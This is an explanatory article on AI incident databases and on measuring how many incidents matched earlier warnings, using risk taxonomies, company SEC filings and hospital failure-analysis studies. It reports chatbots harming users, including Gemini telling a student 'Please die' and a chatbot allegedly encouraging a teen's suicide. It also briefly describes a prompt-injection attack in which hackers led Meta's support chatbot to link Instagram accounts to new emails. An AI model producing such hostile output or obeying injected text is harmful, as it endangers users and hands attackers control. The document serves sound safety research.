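# How many real AI incidents were failures of an anticipated kind

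## How AI failures are recorded and what it means to anticipate one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. Since 2018, several public projects have collected about 9,000 such events, mostly from news stories, including crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful accusations of fraud, scams with cloned voices, and dangerous answers from chatbots. Over the same years, researchers and companies have published long lists of what could go wrong with AI. Comparing the incidents with these lists can help estimate how many were of a kind that someone had described beforehand. This matters for safety work because developers test their systems mainly for failures they can already name.

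In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for homework on the challenges aging adults face. The chatbot called him "a burden on society" and then produced the words "Please die." That January, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors in its annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and other problems.

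Whether Alphabet had anticipated the incident depends on how specific a warning has to be. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with company filings by broad kind of harm, and counted this one as disclosed because "harmful content" covers what the student received. A stricter standard would require a warning that a chatbot might become hostile to the person it was helping, which Alphabet had not given.

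The answer also depends on whose warnings count. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. Amazon's most recent annual report named no AI harm. This shows only that Amazon had not warned its investors; an engineer, an inspector or a union may have seen the danger. "Anticipated" therefore has no meaning until we specify whose warnings count and how closely a warning must match the event. The match could be as loose as the same broad domain of risk or as close as the same harm in the same kind of system.

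A warning here is a documented, dated statement, public or not, that a certain kind of failure could happen, made before it did. Research papers and securities filings contain many. Developers often publish a model card with a new model, describing its uses, limits and risks. For a major release, they may add a system card, a longer report on the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Some of those findings come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing covers only the failures testers thought of, while real use also brings attacks, unplanned uses and behavior that nobody expected.

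A postmortem is a published account of an incident's causes by the developer, the operator, a court or an investigator. Without one, the harm is often clear from the public record but the cause is not. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors frequently lack basic facts about the system involved, some of which are permanently lost. An incident without a known cause can still match a warning about a type of harm, but not one about a type of fault.

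### From news report to database entry

Three public collections supply most of the data. The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 with backing from the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and nonprofits. Its founder, Sean McGregor, modeled it on commercial aviation's accident records and the numbered public catalog of software vulnerabilities. McGregor (2020) explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies repeated one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them.

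The word "incident" was chosen deliberately over several alternatives. McGregor (2026) recalled in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, that "accidents" and "failures" leave out intended harms, and that "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events. The databases therefore include many cases in which the AI system worked as built and a person used it to hurt someone. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, 43% fall under malicious use.

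The route into the AIID is easiest to follow through an example from the handbook for its editors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, imagine a local news report about a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Anyone may submit the article. An editor stores it as a "report", meaning a piece of evidence, and then decides whether it supports an incident record, using five questions:

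- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to produce the harm, in the sense that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
- Is there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If the answers are yes, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, names the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, and assigns a date. When a regulator later investigates the blocked ambulance, its notice becomes another report in the same record. One incident can have many reports; the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 had 18 by 2020. The editors record what sources allege, and do not investigate the events or rule on who was at fault.

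The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is somewhat wider. Under the definition Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a sudden disruption, loss or crisis that becomes public and has caused or could cause harm. The repository also lists controversies, such as Adobe's choice of training material for its Firefly image generator. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that it had 905 entries on May 5, 2024, compared with 657 in the AIID.

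The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), is largely automated. It is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, whose *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups with tags such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 groups a day. A small language model discards those that appear irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then repeat these steps on the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger. Another model writes the title and summary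 and checks the new event against the ten most similar ones already recorded.

The OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, so a near miss that the AIID would record as an incident is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

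Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give more recent sizes for two of the three.

| Collection | What counts as an incident | How entries arrive | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Public submissions, human editors | 1,460 incidents (2026) |
| AIAAIC | Sudden public event that causes or could cause harm; controversies listed as well | Public submissions, reviewed before publication | 905 entries (May 2024) |
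| OECD AIM | Actual harm only; hazards listed separately | Automated reading of news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

Adding these totals would count many events twice. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore merged records of the same event, and kept only the OECD entries that reported real harm to which an AI system had contributed. For the period from January 2016 to early September 2026, they found 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. Another 6,129, about two thirds of the merged record, came from the OECD monitor, which language models compile from the news.

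### Incidents, issues and variants

Two years after the AIID opened, its editors had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no harmful event. At least nine were reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories. Nobody had yet documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian, so the editors had no event to record, but discarding the reports seemed wrong. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier of "issues", defined as alleged harms by an AI system that have yet to occur or be detected.

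The third term, "variant", comes from the same example. If the checkpoint system actually started to misidentify people and every case came to light, editors could not write a full record for each one. They would enter the first as an incident and attach the others as variants, which are distinct events that involve the same system, much the same causes and similar harms.

Atherton and McGregor distinguish a near harm, which is an incident, from an issue by asking what prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, because something outside the system intervened. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually record no near harm, because the safeguard worked. A paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack on a class of models is an issue until someone carries out the attack.

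Issues are useful for studying anticipation because they are dated warnings kept by the same people who record the incidents. The OECD's hazards could serve the same purpose. Paeth and colleagues describe issues as often being "incidents waiting to happen" and plan to align the AIID's term with the OECD's.

The share of failures that count as anticipated depends on how a database treats variants, which are repetitions of a failure already on record. The first record serves as a warning of later failures of the same kind, so a database that gave each repetition its own entry would show a high share anticipated simply because failures recur. Grouping repetitions under the first entry gives first occurrences more weight and lowers the share. The gap between the two methods could be enormous for chatbots because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, even a small rate of "hallucination", the confident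 production of false statements, can affect thousands of people when millions use the system.

The OECD monitor can also create false repetitions by recording one event several times. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. News coverage often continues for months or years, so an analyst who does not merge these records may count the same event twice and mistake its earlier coverage for a warning. Allmendinger and colleagues merged many of these duplicates, but not all, because they told their software to keep records separate when in doubt.

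Dating incidents is also difficult, and it matters because a warning must come before the failure it anticipates. AIID editors use the day of the harmful event if they can establish it. Otherwise they use, in order of preference, the date of the first known harm, the start of a series of events, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, or the publication of their main source. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty component entered the process or when the harm ended. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm started and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later. A warning published in that interval would seem to anticipate the failure, although people were already being harmed.

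### Seven domains and 24 risk types

Deciding whether a warning and an incident are of the same kind requires a list of kinds. Allmendinger and colleagues took theirs from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks compiled from existing classifications. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched the literature for documents that sort AI risks into categories, asked experts what the search had missed, and copied out each risk with its page number. They then chose the existing scheme that fitted best and revised it to include the risks it didn't cover. The database had 1,612 risks from 65 documents by March 2025 and has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

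The result is two classifications. One sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release. The other, used for matching, sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 types. The last column below gives the share of the 65 documents in which Slattery and colleagues found each domain.

| Risk domain | Risk types | Documents |
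|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 71% |
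| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Centralization of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

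Some of these types are very broad. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers a car that fails to brake, a factory robot that drops its load and a coding agent that deletes files. Other types are narrow and recent, such as multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Only 5% of the documents discuss these risks.

Whether an incident appears to have been anticipated also depends on which documents are searched for warnings. The most comprehensive document in the repository covers 19 of the 24 types, and the average is eight. A search of all the documents together will find a precedent for almost any incident at this level.

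MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the same categories to events that have happened. It grew out of a tool that Mylius (2025) described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The tool has a language model classify the raw AIID reports. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The largest domain is malicious use, which is overwhelmingly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the second largest is system safety. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. MIT asks readers to treat such patterns as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and a model classifies the incidents.

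### How recording bends the answer

Any figure for the share of incidents that were anticipated depends on how people and programs record incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AIID and AIAAIC draw primarily on news and trade media, and the OECD monitor uses only those sources. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI harms. Legal reporting requirements add little to the public record. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but does not require the reports to be published, and California's law covers only the gravest events and a few developers of the most advanced models.

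Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an AI failure must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound from one filter to the next. In their example of an event that passes easily, a chatbot gives an American user a shocking answer, which spreads online and draws a statement from the company. At the other extreme, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes the residents of certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about it. The operator eventually replaces the system, and nobody ever names the pattern. The count would therefore miss a harm like this even if it were of a kind nobody had foreseen.

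The second filter probably favors failures of a familiar kind. People who know the words "deepfake" and "hallucination" can recognize an example, and journalists can describe it in a headline. A harm without a name is more likely to pass for bad luck, a clerical error or an ordinary software fault. The OECD's method adds to this effect because its search begins with a list of known AI concepts. The databases would then overstate the share of failures that were anticipated. But the press also likes novelty, and Mengesha and colleagues include "novel" among the features that make an event likely to appear. Familiar failures stop being news, which would lower the recorded share. The databases alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

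Slow social harms are a clearer case. Of the repository's documents, 76% warn about socioeconomic and environmental harm, the largest share for any domain. Yet an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covered 2015 to 2025, showed no more than three AIID incidents in that domain in any year. Job losses and concentration of power develop as trends, while an AIID entry normally requires a specific event. The editors make exceptions, such as a record of the claim that YouTube's recommendations pushed election-fraud videos to the viewers most inclined to believe them. A broader search also finds more cases. Allmendinger and colleagues found 40 incidents of centralized power in the smaller set of 1,901 that they could compare with company filings. Even so, a low count in this domain is poor evidence that the warnings were wrong.

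Sorting incidents into categories can also make an unforeseen event look anticipated. The MIT list has no entry for "something new", so a coder who must pick one of its 24 risk types will find a place for almost any event, which then appears in the table as if someone had foreseen it. The list can also change. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still describes the scheme as having 23 categories, one fewer than it has today. Once a category is added, a researcher can file older incidents under it, including those that happened before anyone had thought of it. Sidhu and colleagues treat the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of real events as an unsolved problem, and they doubt that a list can cover everything without becoming too coarse to be informative. A match with a category is therefore weaker evidence of anticipation than a match with a dated document.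 Atherton and McGregor warn AIID editors against a similar error, hindsight bias, which they would commit by treating a later recall or verdict as proof that the risk was obvious at the time.

The question here is how many of the incidents that happened were preceded by a warning, which is easily confused with how many of the warnings that people issued came true. At the level of risk types, the answer to the second question looks favorable to forecasters, since 22 of the 24 types occur among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. That figure does not show whether anyone had warned of a particular incident before it happened. A high share of anticipated incidents would not prove skill either, because a writer who listed every conceivable harm would have anticipated every incident and been wrong most of the time. The share of warnings that came true can also mislead,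 because when a developer reads a warning and repairs the fault, no incident follows, and the most useful warnings look like false alarms in the records.

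## Deciding whether an incident matches an earlier warning

Two analysts can start from the same incidents and the same documents and still reach very different figures, so it helps to settle the rules of matching before looking at any results. Allmendinger and colleagues built a procedure for company filings that also works, with small changes, for research papers, model cards and other warnings. It has six steps:

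1. Date the start of the harm, and use the date in the database only if no better one exists. If the records give only a month or a year, Allmendinger and colleagues choose the first day of that period. This is the cautious choice, because it rules out any warning from later in the same month or year.
2. Fix the set of warnings. The analyst decides whose statements count, in which documents, and whether a withdrawn warning still counts. For company filings, the set was the risk section of the latest annual report plus any quarterly reports since then, so a warning that the company had dropped no longer counted.
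3. Discard later warnings, however well they describe the event.
4. Classify both sides with one codebook, which is a written list of categories with rules for applying them. Coders label the incidents and the warnings separately and support each label with a quotation. The codebook has to be complete before they start, or they may shape the categories to fit the incidents.
5. Match the two sides. An incident counts as anticipated if at least one of the remaining warnings has the same label.
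6. Check a sample by hand, reading each incident next to the warning that matched it.

Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models instead of people to check whether the company's text described the harm. With each model, 89 of 94 sampled matches passed. One match that failed paired robots that performed poorly in a Tesla factory with Tesla's warning to investors about faults in its cars. The codebook puts both under "lack of capability or robustness".

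The coders looked only at sentences that name AI or an AI technique, and the sentences on either side. A company's general warning about defective products therefore didn't count if it didn't mention AI. But if an incident involved several companies, a warning from any one of them was enough for a match. Adding authors or documents can raise the number of matches but never lower it.

### The share anticipated at three levels

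Let N be the number of incidents in the comparison. For each incident i, let mᵢ be 1 if at least one warning came before the incident and matches it, and 0 if none did. The share anticipated is the average of these values:

A(W, L) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

W is the set of warnings and L is the level of match. If 60 of 200 incidents have an earlier match, A is 60/200, or 30%. The formula gives every incident the same weight, so a chatbot's insult counts as much as a fatal crash. A single warning can also match any number of incidents.

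At the coarsest level, the warning and the incident need only share one of the MIT repository's seven risk domains. At the middle level, they must share one of its 24 risk types. At the most specific level, the warning must describe the harm for the same kind of system or use. Each type belongs to a single domain, so matching by type instead of domain can't raise the share of incidents counted as anticipated. In the company filings, for example, 42% of incidents had no match by domain either before or after the event, and 50% had no match by type.

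The finest level needs a limit on how much detail must match, because no warning describes a future event in every detail. Mengesha and colleagues faced a similar problem when they searched incident databases for answers to precisely worded questions. If a question is about teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's assistance, an adult's death in the same circumstances is only a partial match. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow. If warnings had to name the victim's age and the product, almost none would match an incident. A specific warning therefore counts as a match if the harm and the kind of system or use are the same.

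Whether the Gemini incident matches an earlier warning depends heavily on the level of detail at which the two are compared. The exchange occurred on November 13, 2024, according to Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024). The warning predates it by more than nine months, since Alphabet filed the annual report that mentioned "harmful content" on January 31.

| Level | The incident | Alphabet's earlier words | Match |
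|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Discrimination and toxicity | "Harmful content" and "discrimination" | Yes |
| Risk type | Exposure to toxic content | "Harmful content" | Yes |
| Specific warning | A chatbot tells the person it is helping to die | Nothing about chatbots or hostility toward users | No |

If warnings are matched by domain, the word "discrimination" is enough for a match, so Alphabet would have received credit for anticipating a message telling someone to die even if it had warned only about biased hiring software. Matching by type is more reasonable, since such a message is plainly harmful content. But the warning covers all of Alphabet's AI, and a reader could not have learned from it what to test in a chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues cite it as a typical general warning.

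A different set of warnings might change the last row. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google acknowledges that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially in response to challenging prompts. This warning covers the right system, and Google later said that the message had violated its policies. However, the warning does not describe the harm, and the student said he had done nothing to provoke the reply, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google also revises the page, so an analyst would need a copy dated before the incident.

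Court documents come closer to a specific warning. In October 2024, a few weeks before the exchange, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Google and Character.AI, another chatbot company. According to CBS News, she claimed that a chatbot had encouraged her son to take his life. This counts as a specific warning if encouraging suicide over the course of a relationship is the same harm as abruptly telling a stranger to die. Reasonable coders could disagree, so a study that uses this level should publish its doubtful cases.

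### How many matches chance would produce

If a list of warnings contains all 24 risk types, every incident matches it, so every mᵢ equals 1 and the share anticipated is 100%. A high share therefore means little until we know how many incidents would have matched if the warnings were unrelated to them.

To find this number, pick one incident at random. The probability that it belongs to type k is pₖ, the share of all incidents that are of that type. Let qₖ be the probability that the company or other author responsible for warning of the incident had named type k beforehand. If warnings and incidents are unrelated, the probability that both are true is pₖ × qₖ. Each incident has only one type, so we can add these products to get the chance match, C:

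C = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

K is the number of types, which is 24 in the MIT scheme. For the list of every conceivable risk, each q is 1, so C is the sum of all the incident shares, which is 100%, and the list does no better than chance.

The same formula applies to shorter lists. The average document in the MIT repository covers eight of the 24 types. If those eight were picked at random, each q would be 8/24, and the document would match a third of all incidents on average, whatever the incidents were. The broadest document covers 19 types and would match 79% if they were picked the same way.

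To see how to use the chance match, suppose that ten developers each publish a list of risks and each have ten incidents in the following year. There are only four risk types, and an incident counts as anticipated if the developer had listed its type.

| Risk type (invented data) | Incidents | Developers that named it | Matches expected by chance | Actual matches | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
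| False information | 50 | 8 of 10 | 40 | 45 | 7 of 8 |
| Fraud | 30 | 5 of 10 | 15 | 20 | 3 of 5 |
| Loss of privacy | 15 | 4 of 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Centralized power | 5 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 100 | 19 warnings | 62 | 74 | 13 of 19 |

For false information, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, which gives 0.4, or 40 of the 100 incidents. Adding up the four types gives a chance match of 62%. The developers anticipated 74% of the incidents, which is 12 percentage points better than chance and about a third of the maximum possible improvement of 38 points.

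The last column shows how often a developer that had named a type then had an incident of that type within the year, which happened for 13 of the 19 warnings, or 68%. If all ten developers had named all four types, the share of incidents anticipated and the chance match would both rise to 100%, but only 17 of the 40 warnings, or about 43%, would come true. Padding a list raises the share of incidents anticipated and usually lowers the share of warnings that come true, so a study should report both. The share of warnings that come true also depends on how long the analyst waits, since a warning that has not come true after one year may do so after five.

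The formula is limited when there is only one list, because each q is then either 1 or 0 and C equals A by definition. An analyst can instead compare the list with random lists of the same length. With many companies, an analyst can also use simulation. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and counted the matches again. Shuffling leaves the mix of types and the companies' filings unchanged and breaks only the link between them.

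### Hindsight, late dates and disagreement between coders

Anyone who compares a warning with an incident already knows what happened, and this knowledge can distort their judgment, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them that one of the four had happened. Whichever outcome he named, they considered it more likely than the other participants did and judged the details that pointed toward it more relevant. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

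Hindsight bias can make a vague warning look like a prediction. Someone who has read Gemini's message can easily see it in the words "harmful content", but before November 2024 the same words might have brought to mind violent images or instructions for making weapons. Labeling the warnings separately from the incidents gives some protection, because the person coding a filing isn't looking at a particular incident, but the check by hand gives none because the checker sees both the warning and the incident. One remedy would be to mix in false pairs, such as a warning next to an incident of a different type, and count how many the checker accepts.

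Mistakes in dating mostly make more incidents seem anticipated, because database records tend to lag behind the harm. When Allmendinger and colleagues dated every incident by its database record instead of the start of the harm, 106 more incidents appeared to have been anticipated. Of the incidents for which they knew both dates, a quarter had a gap of at least 485 days, enough time for a company to publish another annual report. They could not remove the problem entirely, because 865 of the 1,901 incidents in their comparison have only a record date.

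Coders can also disagree about the category. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck in the same way as the invented example above:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two language models classified incidents for Allmendinger and colleagues. Their agreement on risk types had a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On 100 incidents, the main model also reached 0.92 against a human coder across all the labels. These values are high, but both models belong to Anthropic's Claude family and may make the same mistakes, so the agreement with the human coder is more reassuring than the agreement between the models.

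MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test with more varied models. Two expert reviewers independently read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident in five ways, including by risk domain and risk type. They used the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each incident. MIT scored eight language models from four developers against these labels.

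For risk domains, most models agreed with the final labels about as often as the two experts had agreed with each other. For risk types, the models that did worse than the experts had lower agreement by about one incident in ten. The models did much worse on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on all five classifications.

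Ten incidents are too few to rank the models, since changing a single label moves a score by ten percentage points. The researchers also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the final score, which probably inflates it. The test does show that a model can classify the same incident differently when asked again. When each model classified the incidents three times, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69%. MIT also required a single category for each incident, although some events fit several. The researchers suggest scoring the relevance of every category instead, which would let an analyst see how many matches depend on a close choice between categories.

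Random mistakes in labeling pull the share anticipated toward the chance match. In the invented example, if coders gave one incident in ten a random label, with common types chosen more often, the share would fall only from 74% to about 73%, but the developers' lead over chance would shrink by a tenth. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. A model that put every unclear incident into the type companies mention most often would make the companies look better informed than they were.

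### What hospitals found when they checked their own lists

Hospitals have compared warnings with failures on a smaller scale and under better conditions. Since the early 1990s, some have used failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the aerospace and car industries. A staff team maps a treatment step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each possible failure by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Hospitals also collect staff reports of mistakes and near misses. Because the list and the reports cover the same process in the same place, a reported failure can match a specific predicted one, rather than just share its risk type.

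*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, by Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), has the best design for measuring anticipation. Before the study began, their hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had listed 23 possible failures in its standard radiotherapy. For 15 months, staff who reported a problem could select a failure from the list or mark the problem as new. A safety officer corrected reports that marked a listed failure as new. Of the 304 reports, 133 were relevant to the analysis, and 91 of those (68%) matched a listed failure.

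Most of that figure comes from one common mistake. In 68 of the 91 matching reports, someone had omitted, mislabeled or wrongly outlined an organ near the tumor. Excluding those 68 reports, only 23 of the remaining 65 (35%) matched. Of the 23 failures on the list, 11 (48%) appeared in the reports. Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether the other 12 were rare, successfully prevented or unreported. Because 42 reports had no match, they added 16 new failures to the list, which were on average about as serious as the original ones.

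Two British studies found similar shares, but neither establishes that the warnings came first.

| Study | Listed beforehand or afterward | Reported incidents | Incidents that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornek and colleagues, radiotherapy | Beforehand | 133 | 91 (68%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom, lung radiotherapy | Unclear | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Shebl and colleagues, two antibiotics | Afterward | 22 | 13 (59%) |

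In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two hospital teams to list the possible failures in giving patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). They then compared the lists with incidents from the previous three years. This comparison measures how much of the incident record the lists covered, and some team members may have remembered the incidents when making the lists. Even so, neither team listed omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem, which accounted for seven of the nine unmatched incidents.

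Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found a similar gap at an English cancer center. Nine of the 13 incidents missing from the center's list were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were scans that staff had not taken. The team had concentrated on wrong actions and physical harm, and had given little thought to steps that staff might leave out. Another incident was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

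None of the three studies estimated the chance match, but another experiment shows how much a list depends on who writes it. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) held two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The workshops had the same facilitators and the same map of the process, and each had five participants with similar jobs, but they used different methods. The first group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the second listed 72 in six. Only 17 of the first group's risks fully matched risks on the second group's list, and another 11 partly matched. From this overlap, Potts and colleagues estimated that there were about 190 risks in total, of which the first group had found 32% and the second 38%.

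It was difficult even to decide whether two of these risks were the same. Two researchers compared the lists independently and reached a kappa of only 0.48, then added the category of partial matches to settle their disagreements. They also compared the lists with earlier investigations of serious incidents at the service, but did not count matches. Those investigations had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a central danger, which was largely missing from both lists because the map that guided the workshops covered only the service's own responsibilities.

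## Company filings compared with 1,901 AI incidents

US law requires companies on the stock market to tell investors every year what could go wrong. These lists are public and dated, so a researcher can look up which risks a company had named by the day its AI system harmed someone. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for 1,901 incidents. In 45% of them, a company involved had already named the type of risk that occurred.

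### What companies must tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, publish an annual report with a "Risk Factors" section. A rule called Item 105 requires this section to cover the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The rule, which the National Law Review reprints, also discourages companies from listing risks that "could apply generically" to anyone. Companies add material changes in quarterly reports and announce major events in separate notices called current reports. A company that misleads investors in these documents can face legal action.

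The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI, so each company decides for itself whether its AI could cost investors money. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of those companies described the risk only in generic terms.

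### How 9,001 incidents became 1,901

Allmendinger and colleagues began with the 9,001 incidents in their merged record. A language model identified the organizations that had provided or used the AI system in each incident. The researchers kept only incidents where at least one of those organizations files reports with the SEC, which removed 6,771 incidents. Private companies, public bodies, individuals and unidentified scammers do not file such reports.

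The comparison excludes another 329 incidents because a filing from before or after the incident was missing. In 144 cases the company had not yet filed an annual report, in 133 the researchers had no earlier annual report with a risk section, and in 52 the company had not filed again by September 30, 2026. The remaining 1,901 incidents are 21% of the original record. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of them, so the results mostly describe those five companies.

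Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the records and news articles for every incident and assigned each a single risk type. The codebook has rules for incidents that could fit more than one type. An incident is classified as false information if a chatbot gives wrong information and someone believes it, as lack of robustness if a coding agent deletes the wrong files, and as malicious use if a person deliberately uses a working system to hurt someone.

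The same model then coded 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Their risk sections contained 7,495 passages that mentioned AI, but only 2,367 named a harm that an AI system could cause. The others covered business matters such as competition, costs and the supply of skilled staff. A warning that AI might malfunction counted as naming a harm, but a warning that it might not deliver the expected benefits did not. The standard was otherwise lenient. If a company listed "cybersecurity" among its AI risks without explanation, that counted as a warning of attacks on its AI systems.

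A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents and every passage in which Opus had found an AI harm. The researchers settled disagreements by hand. A human coder labeled 100 passages without seeing the model's answers. The human and the model agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, about the same as in the check on incidents.

### What the companies had said before and after

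Allmendinger and colleagues compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with the company's next quarterly or annual report. This gives four possible outcomes.

| Risk type named before the incident | Named in the next filing | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% | Hackers use Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% | Snapchat's chatbot posts an unintelligible image on its own |
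| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% | Meta's advertising systems collect data from minors |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% | Speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers |

Companies had named the risk type beforehand in 845 + 7 = 852 incidents. The share anticipated, by risk type, is therefore 44.8%.

The Instagram case is one of the better matches. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI tools exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection is an attack that feeds an AI system text to change what it does. From April 17, hackers took over Instagram accounts, including an old Obama White House account, by persuading Meta's support chatbot to link them to new email addresses.

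Snap, by contrast, named no AI harm in its February 2023 annual report. That August its chatbot, My AI, posted an image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. In October the company added a warning that its AI products might "fail to perform as intended". In the seven cases where a company had named the risk and then dropped it, the company removed the passage because a lawsuit had been settled or temporary arrangements for reviewing content had ended, not because of the incident.

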